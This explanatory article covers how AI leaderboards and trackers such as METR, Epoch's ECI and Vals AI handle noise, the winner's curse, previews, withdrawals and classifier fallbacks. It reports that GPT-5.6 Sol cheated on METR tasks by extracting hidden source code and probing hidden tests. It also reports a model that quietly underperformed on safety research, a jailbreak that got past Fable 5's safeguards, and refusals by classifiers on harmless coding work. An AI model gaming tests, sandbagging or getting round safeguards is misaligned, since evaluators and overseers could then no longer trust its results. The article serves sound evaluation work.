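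### How METR scores cheating

A single scoring decision can determine whether a new model ranks ahead of an older one. In its tests, METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model "cheats" by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids.

Whether GPT-5.4 ranked above or below an older model depended on how cheating was scored. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that the model's 50% time horizon was about 5.7 hours under METR's normal rule and about 13 hours if cheating counted as success. Claude Opus 4.6, released a month earlier, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Smith's article is an AI-generated news item that relays an observer's account of preliminary METR results, so these figures are less reliable than ones METR published itself.

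METR (2026) described the problem for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of Sol's cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
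|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The range is so wide because METR has few very long tasks. If a model cheats on several of the longest ones, leaving out those runs removes much of the evidence about where its success rate drops to 50%. Counting those runs as successes moves the 50% point far beyond the longest task, where the result depends on extrapolating the curve. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities.

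Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that Sol's score under the normal rule, 11.3 hours, is roughly level with one older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and below another, Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the Mythos figure as at least 16 hours. The normal rule gives a model no credit for a task it cheated on, even if it might have been able to solve the task honestly, so a less capable model that doesn't cheat can score higher.

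Counting cheating as success isn't a fair alternative, since finding the answer in a hidden file doesn't show that a model can write the program. Comparing Sol's 270 hours with Opus 4.6's 12 hours would also be misleading, unless METR rescored Opus 4.6 under the same rule.

### Effort, budgets and agent software

A newer model can also score lower because it was tested under less favorable conditions. The happy-number results show how much the choice of prompt can matter. Comparing GPT-4's March version on the plain prompt with its June version on the step-by-step prompt would have shown accuracy rising from 27.0% to 35.2%. When both versions used the step-by-step prompt, accuracy fell by 48.4 percentage points.

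Scores also depend on how much computation a model uses. OpenAI's Pro models use more per answer than the standard versions, and they scored higher on the ECI by 1.76 points for GPT-5.2, 2.06 for GPT-5.4 and 3.04 for GPT-5.5. Each gap is larger than the 0.89 points between Fable 5 and Opus 5. According to flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, the UK AI Security Institute also found in June 2026 that scores change with the inference budget, the amount of computation a model may use on a task.

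METR uses different agent software for different models. It first tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses suitable software and fixes problems that cause false failures. After the main test, it checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish its work. These steps help each model show what it can do, but they also mean a difference between two scores may partly reflect how well METR matched the software to each model.

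A model's name can also refer to more than one version. Barry pointed out in an online comment that METR had tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched in April 2026. Developers can update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior had reversed between the two tests.

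### Models that do less than they can

A newer model may also score lower because it refuses to answer more questions. On a set of public opinion questions, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% in March 2023 to 22.1% in June, often because the newer version responded that it had no personal opinions. A benchmark that marks refusals as wrong would record this as a large decline. Safeguards that send some prompts to a weaker model can also lower scores.

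Some of these declines are intended, such as when better safety training leads a model to answer fewer sensitive questions. GPT-4 answered 21% of a set of these questions in March and 5% in June. With a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around safety rules, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June.

Underperformance is harder to recognize when a model seems to be trying. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it. Final answers alone may make this look like a lack of ability, so testers need other evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a "railfree" version. If a version without safeguards does much better on the same tasks, refusals are a likely cause of the lower score. To check whether a model does worse because of a task's purpose, testers can compare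 its results on equally difficult tasks with different purposes.

### In what order to check the causes

When a newer model scores below an older one, the test is worth checking before drawing conclusions about the model. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.3 hours, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12.

1. Check that both scores come from the same version of the test and the same calculation. METR added Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and corrected a statistical mistake in March. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. A reader who used the old figure for Opus 4.6 would make Sol look worse than it was.
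2. Compare the settings, including the exact model version, reasoning effort, token budget and agent software. If they differ, run both models under the same conditions. It is also worth testing each with the software that suits it best, because identical software can favor one of them.
3. Apply the same scoring rule to both models, then see whether another reasonable rule changes the order. For Sol the rule matters enormously, so its 11.3 hours is weak evidence of a regression.
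4. Look at many benchmarks instead of one. On the ECI, Sol scored 161.06 and Opus 4.6 scored 154.98, and their 90% intervals don't overlap.

The ECI gap also allows a rough check on METR's figures. If 5 ECI points still corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon, as they did at the index's launch, Sol's lead of 6.08 points would imply a horizon of around 28 hours. This is well above METR's central estimate of 11.3 hours but inside its interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

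If a new model still scores lower after these checks, its results across benchmarks help identify the reason. A smaller model will usually score lower on most difficult tests, while an update that shifted a model's strengths should raise some scores and lower others.

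## How much of a new record or a decline is noise?

Small changes near the frontier can easily be noise. Claude Fable 5 took the ECI record in June 2026 by scoring 0.77 points above the previous holder, GPT-5.5 Pro. Claude Opus 5 then scored 0.89 points below Fable 5. Epoch AI gives each of these scores a 90% interval about six points wide, so both the record and the decline could be due to chance.

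A benchmark score is a model's true ability plus error, which comes partly from the choice of tasks and partly from chance in the model's answers. For a model chosen in advance, positive and negative errors balance out on average. But a model is more likely to come first if its error is positive, so the top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high. Statisticians call this the selection bias of a maximum, or the winner's curse.

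### Why the highest score is too high on average

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give a short proof. Take N independent scores from the same distribution, and let F(x) be the probability that any one of them is at most x. The highest score is at most x only if all N scores are, which has probability F(x)^N. The average of the highest score therefore exceeds the average of a single score by

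E[highest] − E[single] = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

A number between 0 and 1 gets smaller when you raise it to a power above 1. So with two or more scores, the difference is positive unless the scores don't vary.

If the models are equally able and the test is right on average, the average score equals their true ability, so the highest score overstates it. If the models differ in ability, the highest score is still, on average, at least as high as the best model's true ability. This is because the highest score is never below the best model's score, which is right on average.

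If models are equally able and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score exceeds their shared true score by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with 2 models, 1.16 with 5, 1.54 with 10 and 2.51 with 100. Going from 10 models to 100 adds only about one standard deviation.

The winner's curse also shrinks quickly if one model is clearly ahead. With two equally able models and an error of 2 points each, the higher score is 1.13 points too high on average. If one model is truly 2 points better, the higher score exceeds that model's ability by only 0.40 points on average, and if it is 5 points better, by 0.04. The effect is therefore worst when several models are nearly tied, as they were at the top of the ECI in the summer of 2026.

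Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on Chatbot Arena, the voting website now called Arena. They entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. A developer who published only the better result would have gained 17 points without improving the model. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097.

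Some developers could choose among many more versions. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models on the site in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. Part of the gain from such testing is real, because the versions differ and the best score often belongs to a better model. The rest is luck. (Singh and several colleagues work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.)

Some of the ECI's data comes from developers' own reports, which creates a related risk. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose results that make a model look good. To reduce this bias, it adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which appear whether or not they favor the model.

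### What happens when ability never changes

To see how noise alone affects the two measures, suppose that AI makes no progress and developers release five equally able models every quarter. Each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. An error of that size is realistic for the ECI, where the intervals of the leading models imply errors of about 1.7 to 2 points.

The current-period maximum is then about 2.3 points too high in every quarter. It falls in half of all quarters, because two neighboring quarters are equally likely to have the higher maximum. Over 20 quarters, there would be nine or ten declines, averaging 1.5 points. The ECI's decline of 0.89 points in the third quarter of 2026 is smaller than that average.

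The running maximum drifts further and further above the truth.

| Quarters so far | Models tested | Average excess of running maximum | Average gap to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 50 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 100 | 5.0 | 2.7 |

The running maximum rises by 2.7 points between the first quarter and the twentieth, even though all the models are equally capable. The gap to record grows by the same amount, so new models seem to fall behind. Noise therefore creates false declines in the current-period maximum and false progress in the running maximum. The false declines usually reverse within a quarter or two, but the false gains remain in the running maximum until real progress exceeds them.

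Noise also makes a decline likely right after a record. If the 14th quarter sets a record in this example, the current-period maximum has a 14 in 15 chance of falling in the 15th, because each of the 15 quarters is equally likely to have the highest score. Fable 5 set its record in the 14th quarter of Epoch's data, so a small drop in the 15th is weak evidence that anything changed.

The long-term rise of the ECI is far too large to be noise. Without progress, on average only 2.3 of the 14 quarters after the first would set a new record. On the ECI, ten did, all in a row. The running maximum also rose by 36 points, compared with less than 3 in the example.

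### Was Claude Fable 5 really better than Claude Opus 5?

Fable 5 scored 162.48, with a 90% interval from 159.33 to 165.76. Opus 5 scored 161.59, with an interval from 158.91 to 164.69. A 90% interval of a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so dividing half its width by 1.645 gives the standard error.

- Fable 5: 3.215 / 1.645 ≈ 1.95 points
- Opus 5: 2.89 / 1.645 ≈ 1.76 points

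If the two errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(1.95² + 1.76²), or about 2.63 points. The observed lead of 0.89 points is 0.34 standard errors, which leaves about a 37% chance that Opus 5 is truly better, given no other information about the models. The same calculation gives a 39% chance that GPT-5.5 Pro is better than Fable 5, so the June record is no more certain than the decline that followed it.

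However, the errors in the two Claude models' scores are probably not independent, because both models took many of the same tests. If those tests favor skills that both models have, both scores are too high, and the shared error cancels out when you subtract one from the other. Epoch also fits the index to all the data at once, so a change in the estimated difficulty of one benchmark can move many models' scores in the same direction.

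The scores are weak evidence that the errors in them are shared across models. The top four models in the September table are within 1.42 points of each other. If they were equally able and had independent errors of about 1.8 points, their scores would span 3.7 points on average. The evidence is weak because the four highest scores in a long list are usually close together anyway.

A given lead is stronger evidence of a real difference between two models when they share more of their error. The table below shows how the result depends on the correlation between the errors of Fable 5 and Opus 5.

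| Correlation of errors | Standard error of the difference | Chance that Opus 5 is truly better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.63 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 15% |

The correlation would have to be about 0.96 to bring the chance below 5%. Readers can't determine the correlation from two separate intervals. They need a paired comparison, which measures the difference between two models on the same tasks.

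Suppose two models attempt the same 500 tasks, and one solves 395 while the other solves 385. If you treat the scores as independent, the lead of 2 percentage points has a standard error of 2.6 points. But if the models had the same result on 470 tasks, and the first alone solved 20 of the remaining 30 while the second alone solved the other 10, only those 30 tasks affect the difference. A paired calculation, which compares the results task by task, then gives a standard error of 1.1 points, making the lead much stronger evidence that the first model is better.

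Epoch already refits its trend lines to 500 "bootstrap samples", which are versions of the index computed from randomly resampled data. It could use the same method for a paired comparison, subtracting Opus 5's score from Fable 5's in each sample and counting how often the result is negative.

METR's published intervals don't provide a paired comparison either. METR resamples groups of related tasks, then individual tasks, then attempts, but does this separately for each model. To compare two models, it would need to use the same random draw of tasks for both.

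Even a paired comparison may not separate models that are close together. In a note published by METR, a researcher who co-wrote its original time-horizon study says the error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller" than those for single models, because models' results are correlated. But the researcher still sees little sense in caring whether a model is just below the frontier, 10% above the previous best or 20% above. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

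Evidence from outside the September table slightly favors Fable 5. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Epoch first scored Opus 5 at 159 and Fable 5 at 161, with a tie on software engineering. Artificial Analysis, however, put Opus 5 one point ahead. Fable 5 is probably slightly better on the ECI's mix of tests, but a tie or a small lead for Opus 5 is still possible.

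Publishers can report a record without overstating it. When Claude Fable 5.1 got the highest score on two tests of office work in September, Artificial Analysis announced the records but added that the model was "effectively tied" with Opus 5. On one of the tests, Fable 5.1 scored 1,694 and Opus 5 scored 1,685.

### Requiring a margin before accepting a record

One remedy is to accept a new record only if it beats the old one by a clear margin. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) developed this idea for machine learning competitions, such as those on Kaggle. Participants submit predictions many times and see a score each time, so they can gradually tune their entries to the quirks of the test data. Their scores can then rise even if their methods don't improve.

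The Ladder algorithm works as follows:

1. Score the new submission on the test data.
2. If it beats the current best by more than a fixed margin, publish its score as the new best, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again and keep the new score secret.

The secrecy in step 3 is essential because it means a participant learns something new only by beating the record by the full margin. On a scale from 0 to 1 with a margin of 0.01, this can happen only about 100 times, so participants can't learn much about the test data.

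Blum and Hardt measured a leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the published best score and the true score of the best submission so far. With k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). No method can guarantee an error below the order of (log k / n)^(1/2). On an ordinary leaderboard, a participant who exploits the feedback can raise the error to the order of √(k/n), which grows much faster with the number of submissions.

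Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. The attacker submitted random guesses, kept those that got more than half right, and combined them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard, the combined entry scored much better than chance, but it did no better than chance on other data. With the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's leaderboard method, the published score stayed within the error that chance alone would produce.

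Blum and Hardt also offered a version that sets its own margin, requiring a new submission to beat the current best by one standard error, calculated from the paired differences between the two. This is lenient, since an equally good submission would pass about 15% of the time. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. Only a few entries in the top ten changed places, and the differences weren't statistically significant. On separate data, only two of the top ten, the entries ranked eighth and ninth, differed significantly from the leader.

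Hardt later proved that a randomized version of the Ladder reduces the error from roughly n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). Participants with several accounts are a harder problem. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An AI developer that tests many private versions of a model is similar to a participant with many accounts.

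Seventeen models have set an ECI record since GPT-4, counting only the best model released on any one day. Under the rule's 2-point margin, without the rounding, only nine would have. Fable 5 would not be one of them, so the record would still be GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.71 from April 2026.

The margin would also have delayed some real gains. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.32 points in February 2024, and an updated GPT-4 Turbo added another 1.10 in April. Neither would have counted as a record, and GPT-4's record would have lasted until GPT-4o in May, 74 days longer than it did. Small gains do count eventually, because the rule compares each model with the last accepted record, not the last release. But any fixed margin is arbitrary for scores close to it. The first Gemini 2.5 Pro would have fallen short of the margin by 0.04 points, and GPT-5.2 Pro would have cleared it by 0.01.

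A margin doesn't remove the winner's curse either. The line is never more than 2 points below the ordinary running maximum, so in the no-progress example it would still be at least 3 points too high, on average, after 20 quarters. The Ladder's guarantee doesn't help much for typical AI benchmarks because they have few tasks. With 500 tasks and 100 submissions, the bound on the error is about 21 percentage points, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee also depends on keeping the scores of models that miss the record secret, and AI trackers publish them.

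### Correcting the top score by resampling tasks

A tracker can also estimate how inflated its top score is and subtract that amount. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, do this by drawing random sets of tasks from a benchmark and ranking the models again on each set. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing the same task to come up more than once.
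2. Rank all the models on this draw, and calculate how much higher the winner scored on the draw than on the full benchmark.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the average.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because scores on smaller sets of tasks are noisier.
5. Subtract the result from the top score on the full benchmark.

The draws are smaller than the benchmark to avoid overstating small leads. If two models are equally capable, one will still be slightly ahead on the full benchmark by luck, and draws of 500 tasks would make too much of that lead look real. Smaller draws are noisier, so nearly tied models swap places more often, as they would on a new set of tasks.

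At the time of the study, SWE-bench Verified had results for 173 entries, each a model combined with agent software. Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was 0.9 percentage points too high and corrected it to 78.3%. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%. Eleven other entries were too close to the two leaders to separate from them.

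The top score on the benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points, so many of the announced records were too small to be convincing on their own. Those seven records weren't necessarily false, because the scores they beat were probably inflated too, and the 0.9-point estimate comes from the leaderboard as of February 2026.

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for inflation in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and on 12 of them the leading group included several models. The largest correction was for a LiveBench test with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

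Xu and colleagues tested the correction by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half at random, choosing the winner on one half and scoring it again on the other. Without the correction, the winner's first score was 2.38 points too high, averaged over the 14 benchmarks. With it, the average error was 0.73 points. These errors are larger than on a full benchmark because each half has fewer tasks. They also simulated benchmarks in which they knew each model's true ability, and there the correction reduced the average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21.

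The correction is much better at removing the average bias than at fixing any single score. In the simulations, it reduced the root-mean-square error of the winner's score only from 1.97 points to 1.55. Xu and colleagues warn that the method can overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise. It also accounts only for chance in which tasks a benchmark contains. Chance in the models' answers, leaked test questions and selective reporting need separate checks.

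The main practical difficulty for a tracker is getting the data, because the method needs every model's result on every task. The corrected running maximum can also fall. If several new models come close to the record without beating it, the top score stays the same but the estimated inflation grows. Readers may find this confusing, since no model has become worse.

### Correcting for chance in the answers

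Running the same model again on the same tasks reduces a different kind of noise. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks to estimate how well a perfect selector would do by sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. The resulting frontier is higher than a normal tracker's because it combines the strengths of many models.

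It is also especially prone to the winner's curse, because it takes a maximum on every question. Suppose that all L models are equally likely to answer a question correctly, and each answers it G times. Fowler and colleagues approximate the excess as

σ × √(2 log L / G)

where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. The formula shows correctly that the bias grows with more models and shrinks with more runs, but it overstates the size. For 21 models and ten runs, it gives 0.78σ, while the exact value for normally distributed errors is about 0.60σ.

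Fowler and colleagues tried two corrections. In the first, they calculated the frontier with different numbers of runs, fitted a curve to the results and extended it to an unlimited number of runs. In the second, they used a statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty and topic, and each AI model's skill at that topic. They then selected the best AI model by its chance of success under these estimates instead of by the raw results.

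The correction lowered the frontier only slightly on average, from 89.4% to 88.8%. The drop was much larger on BigCodeBench, a coding test, where the frontier fell from 53.6% to 49.1%. The frontier hardly changed on several tests where it was already close to 100%.

The extrapolation is uncertain because the simple curve fits well only with about 50 runs per question, and Fowler and colleagues could afford ten. They had to use a more flexible curve, which they checked against simulated data and the statistical model. Even ten runs cost ten times as much as one, which matters most for long tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, one attempt by the best model cost about $2.61, against less than a cent on most of the question-and-answer tests.

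More runs also can't make up for a small set of tasks. If a benchmark's 50 tasks happen to suit one model, running them a hundred times will measure that advantage more precisely without showing whether it extends to other tasks. To confirm a close record, a tracker therefore needs new tasks as well as repeated runs. It could retest the leading models on tasks that played no part in choosing them, but holding tasks back leaves fewer for the main ranking, which makes the original scores noisier.

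## Which models should count when the best one is withdrawn, restricted or unreleased?

A withdrawn model should stay in the running maximum, because withdrawing it doesn't undo its score. It should drop out of the available-model maximum, which covers only the models people can use. A restricted model counts as available only for users who have access to it. Models that developers keep private have no public score, so no public tracker can include them.

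In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it. The model returned in July with a stricter safety filter and scored lower than before on at least one coding test.

### When the available-model maximum can fall

For a stated group of users, the available-model maximum is

A(t) = the highest score among models the group can use at time t, whenever those models came out

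If the group can still use every model it could use last month, and each model performs as it did then, new releases can only add to the comparison. A therefore can't fall, like a running maximum. Unless scores are revised, A falls only when the group loses access to the leading model or when its available version gets worse. A weak new release doesn't lower A, though it can lower the current-period maximum.

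*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used this kind of measure to audit academic papers that test language models. It defined the frontier as the highest-ECI model "publicly or commercially available" on the date of each paper's tests, and compared that model with the best one in the paper. The median gap was 10.45 points across 12,668 papers, though Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the test date for most of them. Among the 746 papers that stated the date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

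They also defined a "deployment frontier", which includes only models that cost at most ten times as much per token as the cheapest base-tier model on the market. They did not calculate it because they lacked past prices. This frontier can fall even if no one loses access to anything. For example, if the cheapest model costs $1 per million tokens, a leading model at $8 is under the $10 cap. If the cheapest model's price then halves, the cap drops to $5 and the leading model no longer counts, although its own price hasn't changed.

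### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities.

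The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Sobhan (2026) also reported for the broadcaster DW in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The two measures for the general public, based on the scores from Epoch AI's September table, were as follows.

| Dates in 2026 | Best available model | Available-model maximum | Running maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
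| 23 April to 8 June | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 161.71 |
| 9 to 12 June | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 162.48 |
| 13 to 30 June | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 162.48 |
| 1 July to 1 September | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 162.48 |

In the last row, we assume that Fable 5 performed as well after its return as before. Epoch AI lists only one score for the model, so the table can't show whether the new safeguards lowered it.

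Users lost access to the highest-scoring model, but they may not have lost any capability, because the 0.77-point drop is well within the margin of error.

A chart may also not show the drop, depending on how the tracker samples the series. A quarterly series would show 161.71 for the second quarter if it used the score on 30 June, but 162.48 if it used the best score available at any time in the quarter. Gringras and Salahshoor tried a version of their frontier sampled on the first day of each month. In 2026, monthly sampling would not show the withdrawal, because GPT-5.5 Pro led on 1 June and Fable 5 was back on 1 July.

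Readers of a leaderboard may not notice that a model has been withdrawn. ProPakistani reported that Epoch ranked Fable 5 first among 198 models, with a score of 161 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, and quoted a 16 June post announcing the record. By then, nobody outside Anthropic had been able to use the model for four days. The ranking was correct as a record of the highest score so far, but it would have misled someone choosing a model that week.

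The answer also depends on which users the tracker is meant to cover. On 26 June the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again, so their best available model returned before the public's did. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait until after 1 July.

The same withdrawal had very different effects on other tests. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 solved 65.5% of APEX-SWE's software engineering tasks on the first attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 45.3%. Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore lowered the best available score on that test by 20.2 percentage points. On APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of professional work such as law and banking, the best available score didn't change, because Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 49.6% to Fable 5's 45.0%.

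### The model's score and the service's score

Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 for dangerous content. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal unless they turn on the same fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how this complicated testing.

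Let f be the share of tasks that the classifiers flag, m the model's average score on the tasks it handles itself, and b the backup model's average score on the flagged tasks. Then

score with fallback = (1 − f) × m + f × b

score with refusals as failures = (1 − f) × m

The model's own score is m, and the other two are scores of the service. Figures for Claude Fable 5.1, the September successor, allow an exact calculation. The testing company Vals AI reports in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that other models helped on 23 of 267 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. It also gives the percentage scores with and without them, from which the number of tasks passed can be calculated.

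| How the 23 fallback tasks count | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| By their actual results | 227 of 267 | 85.0% |
| As failures | 211 of 267 | 79.0% |
| Not at all | 211 of 244 | 86.5% |

Of the 23 fallback tasks, 16 passed, or about 70%. Leaving them out gives the highest score, but that score is comparable with another model's only if both are scored on the same 244 tasks.

The effect was much larger for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The Batch reports that Vals AI measured 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers flagged, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. If both scores come from the same answers, Opus 4.8 contributed the difference of 37.62 percentage points, so the classifiers flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. They flagged at most 44.4%, because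 Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly itself. The lower score is due to refusals far more than to weakness in science, since Fable 5 answered at least 89% of the unflagged questions correctly.

An overall index can hide the effect of refusals. Counting them as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the broader Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5*, the fallback mainly affected four benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA.

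Testers differed in how they treated fallback answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) included them, and they made up 9% of tasks on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported results with and without tasks that used them. On the tasks Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Across all tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%.

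Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, records a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a log instead of in the answer, so a tester who doesn't check the log may mistake a blended score for Fable 5's own. A publicly available model can also be missing from a tracker. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and ARC Prize did not want to hand over its private questions.

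The Batch concludes that the safeguards made direct measurement of Fable 5's capabilities "impossible". That is a fair description of biology and cybersecurity, where Vals AI found that the model refused nearly every question, but testers could measure it normally on tasks that didn't trigger the classifiers.

The available-model maximum should use the service's score, since the service is what people get. That score depends on how they access it. The score with fallback applies to people using Anthropic's apps, and the score that counts refusals as failures applies to developers who haven't turned fallback on.

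A model's score can change without a new release. Anthropic trained a new classifier before Fable 5's return, and acknowledged that it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Mercor reports in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* that the model's APEX-SWE score fell from 65.5% to 54.8%, and names the classifier as the biggest change. Results on Mercor's professional-services tasks were essentially unchanged.

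As a rough estimate from the formula, the classifier would have had to reroute about 53% of the tasks to produce the whole drop, assuming the newly rerouted tasks scored Opus 4.8's average of 45.3% and all others stayed at 65.5%. The true share could be lower if part of the drop was chance (Mercor gives the June score a margin of 6.2 points) or if switching models halfway through a task makes failure more likely.

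On APEX-SWE, the highest score among available models fell from 65.5% to 45.3%, then rose to 54.8%. The drop came from lost access, and the score remained below 65.5% after July because the service was weaker. The running maximum stayed at 65.5%, even though users could no longer get that score.

### Previews and restricted models

Some models never reach the public in the form that testers measure. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected government and technology partners, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, another article in The Batch. Two important trackers still include it.

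METR describes its chart as covering "public" frontier models, but on 8 May it added an early version of Mythos Preview, a restricted model. Under METR's normal rule for cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is well below Mythos Preview's but roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6's, which anyone could use. Sol therefore looks like a clear step back only if the chart includes Mythos Preview.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares how well Mythos Preview and the public GPT-5.5 attack simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed one attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. This difference alone is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is more capable, since two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such tests.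 But Mythos Preview also completed a second, previously unsolved attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

A series limited to public models would leave out Mythos Preview and show GPT-5.5 well above AISI's earlier trend. If the series includes both models, GPT-5.5 may look like a decline. AISI has good reason to include restricted models because it advises governments on how to prepare for them.

AISI's results also improved without a new release. After publishing results for Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which did better. A tracker that dates every score by the model's first release would put this improvement too early.

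A preview can make a later release look like a regression. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on its first ARC-AGI benchmark. The preview scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, which scored 53% at medium effort. A tracker that includes both versions would show a drop of more than 20 percentage points.

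Epoch's table contains only the released o3, which scored 147.06, 2.43 points above the previous record, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 144.63. The two series use different tests, but one shows a decline in April 2025 and the other a record because only the first includes the preview. Including a preview makes the record earlier and, if the released model is weaker, higher. Public models then seem to stall until one passes the preview.

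Previews also make release dates ambiguous. Sobhan reported on 1 July 2026 that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but Epoch dates the model to 9 July. Using the preview date could move it into the second quarter. This wouldn't change the top score in either quarter, because Fable 5 and Opus 5 both scored higher than Sol.

A tracker can avoid some of this confusion by recording who can use each model. Epoch AI includes "Model accessibility" columns in the data for one of its analyses. But a single label can't describe Fable 5, which was public for a few days, unavailable for more than two weeks and then public again in a changed form. To calculate the available-model maximum, a tracker needs to record when each group's access started and ended.

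Epoch's September table contains no Mythos model, so its running maximum covers a narrower group of models than AISI's. If Mythos Preview had appeared there with a score above 162.48, Fable 5 would never have held the record.

### Models that stay inside the company

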